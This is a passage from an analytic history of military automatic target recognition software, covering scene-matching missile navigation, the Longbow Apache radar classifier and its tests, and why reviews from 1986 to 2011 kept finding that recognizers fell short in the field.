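Many researchers think more varied training data would help networks learn the vehicles rather than their backgrounds, at least in part. Liu and colleagues built their data set on that view. They found that networks trained on it did better on other sets of vehicle and aircraft images when only five examples of each type were available, but improved little on ships. Sandia National Laboratories reports that its researchers tested thousands of networks for radar recognition and narrowed the gap between training data and real-world scenarios with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. For example, pasting a vehicle onto different ground breaks the link between the vehicle and the grass in its original image.

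Progress will probably be slower than this suggests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images. If going from 1,000 images to 10,000 adds ten points, adding another ten requires 100,000 images in total. The test images were also taken under conditions similar to the training images, so the trend doesn't show how much data a new site or angle would need.

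When the total number of images is fixed, more variety also means fewer images of each kind, as in Shaya's angle experiment. He notes that more angles might help if each had plenty of images, but he didn't test this. The SARATR-X result gives further reason for doubt, because 180,000 extra images left the model more dependent on the ground. Li and colleagues, who studied that dependence in 2023, doubted that removing the bias would be enough, because the vehicle's own signature is unstable when imaging conditions change.

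Collecting and labeling the data also takes a lot of work. Liu and colleagues needed eight people for six months to collect their images, and 14 labelers and two inspectors for about four months to label them, even though they used civilian vehicles that they could hire and park where they liked. They think radar collections are unlikely ever to match the size of photograph collections. Simulated images can fill some gaps, but they also differ from real ones.

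This problem is hardest for military developers. Defense One pointed out that a company working on driverless cars can collect more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights, but pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle are much harder to get.

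## Which recognizers were fielded, and how did they perform?

Few recognizers entered service, and most of those that did had an easier job than picking out vehicles in a landscape. In 2005 Dougherty's panel reviewed more than 30 years of investment and many attempts to put recognizers into military systems, and listed three successes: software that keeps cruise missiles on course, the classifier in the radar of the Army's Longbow Apache helicopter, and several methods of identifying aircraft in flight. Only the Longbow searches for ground vehicles. The Longbow Apache was far more effective than the older Apache in operational tests, but the Pentagon classified the detailed results, so outsiders don't know how accurately the radar sorts vehicles.

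### Recognizing a landscape

A cruise missile's navigation system drifts during a long flight. Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM) corrects the drift by comparing the ground under the missile with a stored map. A radar altimeter measures the missile's height above the ground, and subtracting this from its altitude above sea level gives the ground's elevation. A series of these readings gives a profile of the terrain along the flight path.

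Suppose the missile measures ground heights of 210, 225, 250, 240 and 220 meters. One strip of the map has heights of 212, 224, 252, 238 and 221, which differ from the readings by 1.6 meters on average. The next strip has 230, 235, 232, 228 and 226, an average difference of 13.2 meters. The software places the missile over the first strip because it matches more closely, then corrects the missile's estimated position.

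Engineers began work on TERCOM in the mid-1960s, and it entered service in the 1980s on the Air Launched Cruise Missile. In the late 1960s, the Naval Avionics Facility in Indianapolis started a related project, the Scene Matching Area Correlator (SMAC), which compared a picture of the ground with a stored one. The first version used optical and mechanical parts. The Tomahawk cruise missile used a later digital version, DSMAC, from the 1980s.

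Both systems match patterns, as template matchers do, but their problem is much easier. A hill doesn't change shape or move under cover, as a tank does when it turns its turret or parks under a tree. The missile starts with a rough estimate of its position, so its true position is almost always within the part of the map it searches. Planners can also avoid flat plains, where every strip looks alike.

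A patch of landscape is also much larger than a vehicle. In *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, a lecture for a NATO series, Licata described putting a white square into a 256-by-256-pixel image of random noise and sliding a matching template across it. The square had to be at least 6 pixels wide to stand out at all from the most similar patch of noise, and even at 8 pixels the margin was small. A scene matcher can compare thousands of pixels, so a chance resemblance is much less likely.

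In 2000, Licata wrote that part of the field had only recently come to consider recognizing a large building or bridge a solved problem. Satellite navigation had helped by giving the missile's position, which could be used to work out the angle from which it would view the building. Vehicles that could move remained hard to recognize.

Dougherty's panel didn't give accuracy figures for TERCOM or DSMAC. It attributed the successes on its list to narrow uses, limited objectives and repeated cycles of development and improvement. The missile software, for instance, only updates the navigation system and doesn't decide what to attack.

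### Aircraft and ships

The panel credited aircraft identification to "multiple techniques" without describing them. In one well-known method, the radar detects the spinning compressor blades in a jet engine. The blades interrupt the echo at a rate equal to the number of blades times the turns per second. An engine with 30 blades turning 100 times a second adds frequencies 3,000 hertz above and below the main echo, while one with 38 blades at the same speed adds them at 3,800 hertz. The software compares the measured spacing with the values for known engines.

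This works only when the radar can see into the engine, and two types of aircraft may use the same engine. But an aircraft in flight has no trees or parked trucks around it, and a fast aircraft's echo is easy to separate from the ground's. The panel thought recognizers could identify aircraft with high confidence, but expected them only to help pilots search small areas for ground targets.

Ships at sea offer a similar advantage. According to Licata, radar-guided antiship missiles had used simple recognizers for years, some of which worked on targets that appeared as a single point. If the target is the brightest object in view, a brightness threshold is enough to pick it out. But brightness alone can't distinguish a warship from a freighter, so someone has to know what is in the area before launching.

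### What the Longbow radar classifies

The Longbow radar sits on top of the helicopter's rotor mast, so the crew can hover behind a hill with only the radar showing. Norris described the system in Flight International in late 1995. The radar sweeps the area, and the software sorts what it finds into five classes: tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, air defenses, helicopters and fixed-wing aircraft. It then ranks the targets by how dangerous or important they are, displays up to 256 of them and can send the list to other helicopters. In tests, crews fired missiles less than 30 seconds after raising the radar above the hill.

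These are broad classes. On the Army's ladder of detection, classification, recognition and identification, telling tracked from wheeled vehicles is only the second step. Each class of ground vehicle also includes vehicles that the crew wouldn't want to attack:

| Longbow class | Intended target | Other vehicles that belong in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked | Enemy tank | American tank, bulldozer |
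| Wheeled | Enemy supply truck | American truck, bus |
| Air defense | Enemy anti-aircraft gun | Friendly anti-aircraft gun |

Even a perfectly accurate Longbow classifier would put an American M1 and a Soviet T-72 in the same class, so the crew would need other information to tell them apart.

The type of radar limits what the software can do. Dougherty's panel described the Longbow as a real-beam radar. Its sideways resolution depends on the width of the beam, because it doesn't combine pulses along a flight path to sharpen the image as synthetic aperture radar does. A radar with a wavelength of 8.6 millimeters and an antenna half a meter wide would have a beam about one degree wide, which would cover 86 meters at a range of five kilometers. A tank is about seven meters long, so the software couldn't compare its outline with a template and would have to rely on other properties of the echo.

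### The 1995 tests

In August 1995, two months before the Pentagon's production decision, *Longbow Apache Helicopter*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, described several unresolved problems with the helicopter's radar. The radar had misidentified some targets in earlier tests and failed to detect others. Engineers had also found it difficult to develop radar software for different types of terrain, and defense officials were still concerned about the radar's performance against stationary targets.

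Stationary vehicles are harder for a radar to separate from the ground because it can't use their motion. Norris reported that clutter had prevented the radar from classifying stationary targets properly and that the problem had since been solved, but he didn't cite test results for the fix.

The Army had already run its main operational test in California from January to March 1995. Crews first fired missiles at China Lake. A company of Longbow Apaches and a company of older AH-64As then flew mock battles at Fort Hunter Liggett against a battalion-size force with strong air defenses. A scoring system removed casualties from the battle as they occurred.

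According to Norris, the enemy "destroyed" 30 of the older helicopters and only five Longbows, and the helicopters with the radar destroyed more than four and a half times as many targets. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office reviews such tests independently of the services, rated the new helicopter "substantially more effective" than the old one in *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, part of the office's annual report for fiscal year 1997. The new helicopter could also attack targets through obscuration that stopped the AH-64A.

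This is good evidence for the whole weapon system but weak evidence for the classifier. The Longbow company also had a data link for sharing targets and a new missile that crews could fire and forget, whereas crews with laser-guided missiles have to keep a laser on the target until the missile hits, which exposes them to air defenses. A radar that found every vehicle but couldn't tell a tank from a truck might have produced much of the same gain, and the Army didn't test one. Also, if every vehicle in a mock battle belongs to the enemy, a wrong label may waste a missile but can't lead to an attack on a friendly crew.

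Officials who had seen more of the data disagreed about the results. The Army's program manager told GAO that the system had performed so well that the Army ended the operational test early. A Pentagon official who oversaw developmental tests was dissatisfied because the Army might not finish testing against combined countermeasures and hadn't integrated the radar, missile and aircraft results. Another official, responsible for operational tests, considered the results generally good, with a few weaknesses whose importance nobody had yet determined. The Pentagon was still analyzing the classified results when GAO completed its review. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that October.

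### False returns in the missile

The mock battles also showed that Longbow crews often overrode the software that chose how to fire and launched from behind cover, so that the missile had to find its target after launch. Doing so protected the helicopter, but nobody had tested this way of firing with live missiles.

The missile then has to recognize the target itself. If a tank drives at 10 meters a second and the missile starts looking for it 20 seconds after the radar located it, a missile without the tank's direction would have to search a circle with a radius of 200 meters, or about 0.13 square kilometers. After 40 seconds the circle would cover 0.5 square kilometers, with four times as much clutter. The radar can shrink the search by accurately measuring the tank's speed and direction. In its fiscal year 2017 review of the AH-64E, the next version of the helicopter, DOT&E reported that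 the helicopter's radar and targeting sight sometimes passed wrong target velocities to a newer missile without alerting the gunner.

Before firing live missiles, the Army simulated the shots on computers, tested the missile's guidance section in the laboratory and flew its seeker on an aircraft. It planned eight live firings at moving armored vehicles but suspended them at the fourth. According to DOT&E's *Longbow Apache*, in the annual report for fiscal year 1999, the missile's software produced many unexplained false returns on possible targets. The office concluded that the Army wouldn't have found this fault without realistic field tests. The Army planned to correct the software and repeat the fourth shot.

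The Longbow also had faults unrelated to recognition. GAO's *Longbow Apache Fire Control Radar* (1997) reported that the radar's transmitter didn't work properly in the cold. Later that year, GAO's *Apache Longbow Helicopter* (1997) recommended delaying a multiyear contract because about 85% of the radars would use a redesigned transmitter.

### A radar for tank battles

The first unit received the radar in 1998, and according to Lockheed Martin's *LONGBOW® FCR*, 500 have been delivered to the Army and foreign customers. The Army has used the helicopter in combat, but public accounts of those operations contain little about the classifier. DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2004, also titled *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, concluded that recent deployments had confirmed the favorable assessment of 1995. It based this conclusion on the helicopter's firepower and ability to survive small-arms fire, and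 didn't report how often the radar classified vehicles correctly.

By 2006 crews in Iraq and Afghanistan were removing the radar. An Army officer quoted in *older is better* (2006), on Military.com, described it as "designed for a different fight". StrategyPage's *Longbow Dies In the Mountains* (2006) explained that it was of little use in residential areas, where crews usually wanted to see a target before firing. It also added weight, which matters most in thin, hot air. Published weights range from 300 to 1,500 pounds.

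The crews' targets had changed, so the removals don't show that the radar had become worse at classifying vehicles. In a town, the label "wheeled vehicle" would fit nearly everything on the road, and crews needed to know who was inside.

In 2019, the makers announced that a modernized version of the radar had completed an Army follow-on test, with twice the detection range and better detection of drones, as ASDNews (2019) reported. The announcement didn't include classification accuracy. DOT&E's *AH-64E Apache*, from its fiscal year 2019 report, recorded that developmental tests of the wider Apache upgrade in 2018 had found multiple deficiencies affecting several subsystems, including the fire control radar. The radar remains in production use, and Lockheed Martin's *Unmatched Force-Multiplier* (2025) still advertises automatic detection, classification and prioritization of targets.

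### Comanche

After the Apache, the Army's most important user of recognition software was to be the Comanche, a reconnaissance and attack helicopter. Ratches wrote in 2011 that the technology had previously focused on finding targets for the Comanche. The Army also planned to put a modified Longbow radar on some Comanches, according to GAO.

By 1995, after repeated delays, the Pentagon had postponed the decision on full production of the helicopter until 2006. The first six aircraft were due by 2001 but weren't to carry weapons until 2004. In February 2004 the Army canceled the helicopter and said it would spend the money on other helicopters and unmanned aircraft.

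The cancellation ended the whole aircraft program, so it doesn't show whether the recognizer worked. Ratches gave no scores for the Comanche's software because current performance figures were classified. The recognizer that the Air Force dropped from its LANTIRN pod is a clearer case of recognition failure.

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then shifted the Army's interest from aiming weapons to watching places for long periods. Ratches considered this a potentially easier task and reported some success with change detection, which compares a new image with an earlier one of the same place. Like the scene matchers on cruise missiles, this software works from a stored image of one location, so it can detect a truck that has appeared beside a road since yesterday without stored examples of trucks.

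### SAIP and the image analysts

SAIP, DARPA's system for image analysts, was in some ways a better test of aided recognition than a helicopter. Analysts used Lincoln Laboratory's radar recognizer during exercises in the late 1990s and could check each report against the image. The accuracy figures that Novak's team published came from tests of the classifier without analysts, so we can't tell from them whether the software helped analysts find more targets.

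SAIP isn't among the successes that Dougherty's panel listed in 2005, and the panel's findings suggest why a system like it would have struggled. The panel wrote that the user interfaces of recognizers were "rudimentary and often substitute one type of confusion for another", which was one reason analysts resisted them. It also expected recognizers to make analysts more productive without reducing their workload. An analyst who can check 120 objects an hour will still check 120 with the software, but more of them will be targets if the software chooses well.

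The military also made little use of wide-area radar images, the kind SAIP was built for. The Global Hawk drone carried ordinary and infrared cameras as well as radar. By 2005 its operators preferred the ordinary camera on clear days and the infrared camera on clear nights, because analysts could recognize objects more easily in those pictures. They used the radar only when the other sensors couldn't collect images, and then only in the mode that takes detailed images of small spots.

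The panel's comments covered recognizers for image analysts in general, so they don't establish what happened to SAIP. Cost, computing hardware or a change of sponsor could have ended it even if the analysts had liked it.

### A library collected with the wrong sensor

Dougherty's panel described a clearer failure of recognition in an unnamed program that updated its sensor after collecting its signature library. The recognizer did worse with the production sensor, but the panel did not report by how much.

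An improved sensor can cause this kind of failure. Suppose the development radar spreads the echo from one corner of a tank evenly over two neighboring pixels. Scaled as in Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 classifier, the template has the values 0.71 and 0.71. A sharper production radar puts the whole echo into one pixel, giving 1 and 0. The correlation between the template and the new image is 0.71, barely above the 0.7 that the Lincoln classifier required. Speckle or a slightly different viewing angle would push it below the threshold.

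Blurring the new images to match the old library would have discarded the improvement, and collecting the signatures again would have meant paying for the flights and vehicles twice. A program with accurate geometric models could instead calculate new templates for the new sensor, as Sandia's engineers later did for their radars. The panel found that programs didn't always recognize or fund the work of updating signature libraries.

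Licata had warned in 2000 that developers couldn't design the sensor and the recognizer separately. Companies had sold recognizers as "black boxes" for use with somebody else's sensor, which in practice led to requirements for perfect images under all circumstances. He expressed a missile's chance of finding its target as the product of four probabilities: that the target is one the recognizer was designed for, that the sensor delivers a good enough image, that the mission planning data are still current and that the user operates the system correctly. If these were 95%, 85%, 80% and 95%, the chance would be about 61%. Licata cautioned that nobody had proved the formula and that the factors affect one another.

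Licata judged efforts to sell recognizers to the users of guided missiles "largely unsuccessful". Some people blamed slow computers and the lack of modern connections between missiles and aircraft. Licata agreed that these limited the market but thought they didn't explain why customers increasingly believed that recently tested systems hadn't lived up to their developers' claims in realistic settings. He expected a major missile program that needed a recognizer to go ahead without one if none was ready for production, as earlier programs had when they couldn't find an affordable radar seeker for bad weather.

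## Why did reviews keep finding the same gap?

Between 1986 and 2011, reviewers repeatedly found that target recognition software worked in simple scenes but fell short of what the military needed. The evidence best supports two causes. Recognizers performed poorly in conditions missing from their training data, and military tasks grew harder as the software improved. The shortfall kept surprising buyers partly because there was no way to measure clutter. Secrecy and uneven funding probably slowed progress, but recognizers whose developers had money and classified data also fell short.

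### The verdicts

Bhanu did the work for his 1986 survey at Ford Aerospace, which had built a simple version of the multisensor recognizer he recommended. He thought better sensors, algorithms and chips had finally made the goal feasible. In 1993 he and T. L. Jones published a second survey, which listed unsolved problems in image understanding. Ratches was the lead author of the Army laboratories' 1997 review, and in 2011 he wrote another alone, for readers outside the military who might be able to help.

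| Review | Written for | Verdict | Main remedies proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhanu, 1986 | An engineering journal | Good scores on very limited data, partial success in practice | Use context, structure and range as well as shape |
| Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993 | Lincoln Laboratory's journal | No single approach satisfactory, and algorithms "far from complete" | Blend several techniques, share databases, generate synthetic data |
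| Ratches and colleagues, 1997 | An engineering journal, on the Army's own research | Useful in some low to medium clutter when there are few types of target | Combine sensors and develop a theory of image content |
| Dougherty, 2005 | The Secretary and Chief of Staff of the Air Force | No "silver bullet" in the near term | Steady funding, signature libraries, independent tests, better displays |
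| Ratches, 2011 | An engineering journal | "Largely deficient" compared with requirements | New algorithms, especially from universities |

The list isn't complete. VisionBib's *ATR* bibliography includes surveys and reviews dating from 1966 to 2023. The Pentagon also cited a 1997 Defense Science Board report when it paid for standard tests. GAO's reports on LANTIRN and the Longbow Apache each covered a whole weapon system, of which recognition was a small part.

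The verdicts of 1997 and 2011 differ because the reviewers judged recognizers by different standards. In 1997 the Army's reviewers asked whether recognizers could do anything useful, while in 2011 Ratches compared them with what commanders wanted. He still thought recognizers could help in simple scenes.

Dougherty's panel was also more positive than its best-known phrase suggests. It judged that software could already guide a weapon in the last part of its flight, after someone had chosen the target. It made five recommendations. The Air Force should:

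- design each recognizer together with its sensor, its users and their tactics
- connect operators and developers over classified networks, so that they could share data and try out new software together
- have an independent body certify recognizers before buying them
- study the wider problem of identifying ground targets, of which image recognition is a small part
- keep investing

The Army's reviews mostly concerned infrared images, and the Air Force's mostly concerned radar. Because they reached similar conclusions about such different sensors, the main cause was probably not specific to either sensor.

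### What each explanation predicts

Each of the main explanations, if it were the chief cause, should have left a different trace in the record:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Training data too narrow | Accuracy falls when conditions change, and recovers when developers add data from the new conditions |
| No measure of clutter | Nobody can predict a score without running the test |
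| Disputes over representative data | Scores differ between developers and evaluators, even for the same software |
| Episodic funding | Recognizers with steady support do much better |
| Secrecy | Developers with military images do much better, and open data closes the gap |
| Harder tasks | Scores on a fixed task rise while the verdicts stay the same |
| Too little information in one image | People do as badly as software on the same images |

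### Narrow training data

In 1986 Bhanu blamed the gap on limited databases, signatures that changed from one occasion to the next, clutter shaped like targets, and partly hidden vehicles. In 1997 Ratches and colleagues reported that early recognizers were much less accurate on targets or in surroundings missing from the training set.

Later radar tests support this explanation. Neural networks that correctly identified about 96% of vehicles at familiar sites identified at most about a third at new ones. Adding the missing conditions helped in some cases. For example, templates built from several variants of a vehicle recognized variants better than templates built from one.

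But developers could never have collected every possible image. Bhanu recommended 10 to 200 samples for each viewing direction, vehicle type and scenario. With 10 types, 72 directions and 20 scenarios, that is between 144,000 and 2.9 million images. Ratches and colleagues calculated that a television picture of 100,000 pixels with 32 shades of gray can take about 10^150,000 different forms. Most of these would look like random noise, but the number shows why a recognizer can't store every possible scene and has to use the scenes it has seen to recognize new ones.

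In the Army's test with eight types of vehicle, human observers were right 59% of the time and recognizers 29%. This suggests that the problem was narrow data combined with software that made poor use of it. But people have also spent a lifetime looking at objects, which is itself an enormous training set, so the difference in data might explain the whole gap. The Army's test can't settle this because it didn't vary how much the people or the recognizers had seen.

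### No measure of clutter

Engineers can measure a camera's sharpness or noise, but they have no accepted measure of how hard a scene is to search. Ratches and colleagues described several attempts to create one, none of which predicted performance well. One divided the difference in brightness between the target and the background by the variation within the background. Another measured texture by counting how often particular shades of gray occur at neighboring pixels. Others used measures from information theory.

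A brightness ratio can be nearly the same for two backgrounds that cause very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose a tank is 20 units brighter than a field of gravel, where brightness varies from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 5. The ratio is 4. If the tank is instead in a field of smooth sand, where tank-sized boulders as bright as the tank cover 7% of the ground, the standard deviation is again about 5, so the ratio is still close to 4. The gravel will cause few false alarms because its variations average out over an area the size of a tank. The sand has about 2,700 boulders per square kilometer, and each could cause a false alarm.

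Ratches concluded in 2011 that a good measure would have to include how much the target stands out from its surroundings. The Army's reviewers had suggested sliding pictures of the target across the scene and recording how well each patch matched. This would count boulders that resemble the target, but it is nearly the same as running a template matcher. The result would depend on the chosen templates, and a recognizer that worked differently might do well on a scene the measure rated as hard.

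The problem existed before the software, but it was easier to overlook because cautious human observers raised few false alarms. Recognizers raised so many that testers couldn't ignore the background.

In 1997 the Army's reviewers found little correlation between known image measurements and a recognizer's performance. Skeptics in the field thought that the lack of a good image measure, together with the variety of algorithms, made it impossible to predict performance. A buyer therefore could not use a recognizer's score in one place to predict how it would perform in another.

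However, a clutter measure would have warned the buyer sooner without making any recognizer better. The lack of one explains why recognizers did worse in later tests than developers had promised, but not why they fell short of what commanders needed.

### Arguments over what is representative

No test can include every vehicle, background and time of day, so someone has to choose a sample. Ratches called this choice "a major bone of contention" between government evaluators and industrial developers. Evaluators wanted images that would stress the software enough for soldiers to trust it. Developers needed to know the mission in advance to design for it, and they had reason to object to being tested on conditions nobody had mentioned.

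The mix of scenes can change a score by many points, since the same recognizer will do better in a test with most vehicles in the open than in one with most at the edge of a wood. Both tests may be run honestly, but without a clutter measure or reliable information about where an enemy will park, neither side can prove its mix is right.

These disputes only partly explain why claims and test results differed. In the tests that Dougherty reported, outside evaluators chose and documented the conditions, and the software still reported half of the non-target vehicles as targets when set to find most targets. A different mix of vehicles could have changed the average without making the software better at rejecting trucks.

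### Money and signature libraries

According to Dougherty, the Air Force had usually paid for recognition research as part of a particular sensor or aircraft program, with long "dry spells" in between. These gaps did the most harm to signature libraries, because they need new images whenever a sensor changes or a new target appears. The panel wanted the Air Force to collect and maintain these images continuously, without waiting for the next sensor program.

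Some evidence is consistent with the funding explanation. When the unnamed program changed its sensor, its library no longer matched. The successful systems all went through repeated cycles of development, and the Longbow recognizer took more than ten years. But these systems had narrow tasks, so their success doesn't show what steady funding would achieve on a harder task.

In October 2004, a review panel of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board praised the Air Force Research Laboratory's target recognition work as exceptional. The laboratory had a clear plan, skilled staff and a national database, yet the panel still found the technology unready for autonomous weapons. Good research management wasn't enough to solve the problem in the time available, though the laboratory might have done better with more stable support.

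Slow computers were once a more popular explanation. Bhanu hoped new chips would help, and the Army's reviewers thought early processors had held performance back. By 1997 a DARPA processor called Aladdin, measuring 2.5 by 4.5 by 6 inches, could run recognition functions on 30 small images a second. Ratches and colleagues concluded that the field needed new ideas more than a big increase in computing power. Later neural networks used far more computing and reached 99% on the public MSTAR images, but results at new sites suggest that speed alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

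### Secrecy

In 2011, Ratches gave secrecy as a reason for the shortfall, after the difficulty of the task itself. Secrecy kept infrared images of military vehicles away from many academics, which he considered a serious loss because he thought the most promising ideas would come from universities.

Radar provides a partial test of whether secrecy was the main obstacle, because the government released the MSTAR images in the 1990s. If it was, open data should have led to recognizers that worked in new places. Scores on the images eventually approached 100%, but much of that success depended on test images that closely resembled the training images. The companies in the 2005 tests had the advantage of working with military sponsors, but their recognizers still couldn't reject ordinary vehicles.

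Secrecy was probably not the main cause of the gap, although MSTAR is an imperfect test of that. It covered few vehicles and only simple backgrounds, so universities had little chance to work on the hardest conditions. A large open collection with forests, towns and hidden vehicles would have been a better test.

Secrecy also limits the public evidence for the gap itself. Ratches wrote that recognizers were reliable enough for only a few military uses, but added that this was hard to support without classified sources. Readers without access to those sources can't check his claim or rule out successes he couldn't mention.

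### Harder tasks

During the Cold War, the standard problem was a mass of Soviet tanks coming through the Fulda Gap, a lowland route into West Germany. A recognizer that could find a tank and tell it from a truck would have been valuable. By 2011, according to Ratches, soldiers in cities needed to know whether a person intended to attack them. Some also wanted "fingerprinting", or recognizing one particular vehicle, such as the one whose driver had planted a roadside bomb.

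Dougherty's panel noted in 2005 that the Air Force had also come to care about buried objects and the insides of buildings. A tank recognizer can't handle either, however good it is at finding tanks.

The Army's model landscape is the best test of this explanation because the task changed little for years. By 1992, accuracy at identifying three types of vehicle had risen from chance to about two-thirds, so the software was improving while the reviews kept describing a shortfall.

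But harder tasks better explain why the gap persisted than why it existed. Bhanu described high false alarm rates in 1986, when the targets were tanks and trucks in the countryside. The 2005 radar tests also used military vehicles, and the recognizers still confused them with other traffic.

### Too little information in one image

Perhaps a single thermal or radar image doesn't contain enough detail to distinguish a tank from everything that resembles one. In that case no algorithm could succeed, and all developers would reach about the same limit.

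For infrared, the Army's comparison argues against this. On the same images, people raised far fewer false alarms than recognizers and were better at telling eight types of vehicle apart. The images therefore contained information that the software wasn't using. Some of it was probably context. Bhanu showed an image in which a simple filter had marked many possible targets, and the software picked out the three real ones by using the fact that they stood along a road. (An enemy who learned of this rule could park in a field.)

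The average human observer also misidentified about four in ten vehicles in the eight-type test, so the images did impose some limit. In one Army test, adding a second sensor cut the recognizers' false alarms by almost a factor of ten, which shows that more information helped software that wasn't using all the information it already had.

The evidence for radar is less clear. Dougherty reported that several developers' recognizers gave consistent results on the same sequestered images, even though developers often chose different features and training methods. This makes a flaw in one company's algorithm an unlikely cause. It points to something the developers shared, but that could be any of three things:

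- the images, which may not have contained enough detail
- the training data, which may have lacked the same conditions for everyone
- the basic method, since most recognizers compared images with templates

Dougherty didn't publish the spread between developers, so "consistent" could mean nearly identical or only broadly similar.

Evaluators could have distinguished between these possibilities by giving the same images to trained radar analysts. If the analysts had also mistaken half of the other vehicles for targets, the images would probably have been the limiting factor. The public account includes no such comparison. In early experiments, sharper radar images reduced false reports, which suggests that a lack of detail was at least part of the problem.

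A theoretical limit would be even more useful. Ratches and colleagues wanted mathematicians to calculate the best score any algorithm could achieve on a given kind of image, so that developers would know how much they could still improve. By 1997 researchers had taken a first step by calculating limits on how accurately software could estimate the direction a target faces. Calculating a limit for a cluttered scene is much harder because it requires a description of clutter, which researchers still lacked.

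### Who writes reviews, and when

The reviews all came from people who worked in the field. Dougherty worked for Raytheon, and other members of his panel came from the contractor SAIC and the research organization MITRE. All three organizations also gave presentations to the panel. Three government advisers came from the Air Force directorate whose research the panel praised. The panel needed these people's knowledge, but their organizations could benefit from more research.

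"Promising, but not ready" is a convenient verdict for researchers because it justifies more funding, which a solved or hopeless problem would not. The panel's call for continued investment is therefore weak evidence that money was the main obstacle. Its false-alarm figures are much more credible, since they came from outside tests and embarrassed the developers.

Reviewers also tended to study the hardest jobs. Dougherty's panel concentrated on using radar to search for mobile targets in bad weather, and Ratches chose ground combat, which he called extremely difficult. They gave only a few paragraphs to tasks that software could already do, such as matching terrain for cruise missiles. Leaving out most of the solved problems made the field seem to be failing.

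The timing of the reviews may also matter, because senior officials are more likely to ask for a study when they are dissatisfied. The Air Force's leaders asked Dougherty's panel to examine the conditions that limited recognizers and find a way to get them into use faster, so they probably already thought progress was too slow.

The reviews weren't independent either. Ratches was the lead author of two of them, the 1997 review referred readers to Bhanu and Jones, and in 2011 Ratches praised Bhanu's 1986 survey. Their five similar verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from five independent groups. But these biases can't explain the measurements, such as the comparison between people and software or the sequestered tests.

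### Was it the same gap?

Nobody can plot how the gap between laboratory and field performance changed from 1986 to 2011, because the reviewers counted false alarms in different units and, by 2011, the most recent figures were classified.

Two radar tests at about the same resolution allow a rough comparison. In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory's recognizer found 70% of camouflaged vehicles with about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometer. The 2005 recognizers found 50% at a rate of 0.02 and 90% at a rate of 1. If detection rises linearly with the logarithm of the false alarm rate between those points, the 2005 recognizers would have found about 78% at a rate of 0.3.

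That looks like a modest improvement over twelve years, but the tests differed enough that the real improvement could have been larger, or there could have been none. Lincoln's vehicles were all under radar camouflage, which made them hard to detect. The 2005 tests had four times as many target types, in more varied states. Lincoln's false alarm rate was also uncertain because its test area was small.

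The Army's model landscape allowed a fairer comparison over time, but the published chart of progress stops at 1992. Ratches wrote in 2011 that the technology had not advanced rapidly. Progress may have slowed after the gains from template matching, but he may also have come to expect much more of the technology.
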